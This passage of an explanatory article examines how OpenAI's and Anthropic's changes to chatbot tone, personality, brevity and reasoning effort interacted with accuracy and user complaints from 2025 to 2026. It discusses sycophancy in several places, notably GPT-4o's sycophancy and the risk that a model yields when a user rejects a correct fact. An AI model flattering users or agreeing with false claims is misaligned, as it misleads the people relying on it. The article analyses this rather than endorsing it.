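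OpenAI faced the same choice when it wanted to add a style instead of removing one. In July 2025 it introduced study mode, in which ChatGPT asks students questions instead of giving them the answer. Study mode ran on system instructions, and OpenAI warned in the release notes that its behaviour could be inconsistent across conversations. The company planned to train the behaviour into its main models once it had learned from users what worked best. Training might make the questioning more consistent, but the model might then also respond with questions when someone just wants the answer, whereas an instruction affects only the conversations that include it.

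### Complaints about GPT-5's tone

When GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model on 7 August 2025, some users found it too reserved and professional. Five days later, OpenAI put GPT-4o back in the model menu for all paid users. On 15 August it made GPT-5's default personality warmer, with small acknowledgements such as "Good question" and "Great start".

In its note, OpenAI said its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy after this change, but it defined sycophancy as excessive flattery that can feel insincere. A model can also agree with a user's false claim without flattery, and the note includes no results for factual accuracy in conversation. The change was much milder than Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth training, though, so it may not have affected accuracy.

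Some users did not want more warmth. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* reported a backlash against the August change. In BGR's *AI Personality Changes*, a long-time user wrote that they did not mind GPT-5's colder manner as long as the chatbot could do its job. OpenAI nevertheless introduced GPT-5.1 Instant in November as "warmer by default and more conversational". Complaints about overfamiliarity followed, and these led to the first goblin count.

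Within about three months, OpenAI received complaints that its default model was too cold and that its successor was too familiar. These complaints may have come from different people. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) reports that users have formed strong attachments to ChatGPT's personality and have rebelled against changes. People with strong attachments are probably more likely to complain, so the complaints are a poor guide to what most users prefer.

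OpenAI has kept adjusting the default conversational style since then. The table lists some of these adjustments from its release notes, along with other changes announced at the same time.

| Date | Model | Change in manner | Announced with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded tone | Clearer, more relevant advice |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" | Nothing else |
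| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fewer unnecessary questions and emoji | Better factual reliability and image understanding |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses | Removal of canvas, a separate editing feature |
| 24 June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Less templated formatting, more restraint | Better handling of complex instructions |
| 6 August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | More focused answers | More reliable facts |

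Like the launch of GPT-5.3 Instant, most of these updates combined several changes, so they can't show whether style affects ability. They do show that a developer can change a model's style and improve its accuracy at the same time, but the accuracy might have been higher still in the old style.

The June update is hard to classify even as a change of style. OpenAI said the model should adapt more effectively when users add constraints or push back, instead of repeating its original approach. Adapting is helpful when a user rejects a hotel because it costs too much, but it would be sycophantic when the user rejects a correct fact. A launch test would have to include both kinds of objection, since a model could get better at handling the first while getting worse at the second.

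The release notes up to 30 October 2026 record no second withdrawal of a model because of its tone. By then, more aspects of a response counted as style. On 7 October, OpenAI introduced a version of GPT-6 in ChatGPT that can choose between plain text, diagrams and interactive tools such as calculators.

### When users notice before the developer

The closest comparable case at another company is Anthropic's April 2026 investigation of Claude Code, which led Anthropic to withdraw the brevity instruction. Anthropic tested the prompt line by line, so it has firmer evidence about the cause than OpenAI had for either of its diagnoses. Anthropic also says that the wordiness it was trying to reduce makes Opus 4.7 "smarter on hard problems".

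The other two causes were not changes of style. One was a bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude then seemed forgetful and repetitive and made odd choices of tools, because it no longer had a record of why it had started a task. Users who saw only the conversation might have concluded that Anthropic had given Claude a more careless personality.

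The remaining cause was a new default. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of thinking could make the program appear frozen. In testing, Anthropic had found that medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and a selector to make the setting more visible, but most people stayed on medium, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. High effort had been available throughout. Most users may get a model's default performance even when they can restore its best performance themselves.

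OpenAI had a similar problem with thinking time. In January 2026 it shortened the thinking time for two GPT-5.2 Thinking settings and unintentionally shortened it for a third, Extended. It restored Extended on 4 February. A user who noticed worse answers then could have blamed the model's personality, especially since OpenAI also changed GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality in January.

At Anthropic, the three problems affected different users at different times, so they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first, the company could not reproduce the complaints in its own tests or everyday use. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. For changes that might lower intelligence, it plans longer trial periods and gradual releases. These measures would help with a problem like the brevity line, but less with one like GPT-4o's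 sycophancy unless someone thought to include a test for it.

In all of these cases, and when Grok gave offensive replies in July 2025, the developer explained a problem that users had already noticed or could see for themselves. A company might never investigate a style change that made answers slightly less accurate without annoying anyone, and it would have little reason to write about one that did no harm. Published post-mortems therefore can't be used to estimate how often style changes damage performance.

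Even the reasons developers give at the time can be incomplete. On 17 March 2026, OpenAI told users it was retiring Nerdy to simplify their options and improve response quality. It published the explanation about goblins six weeks later.
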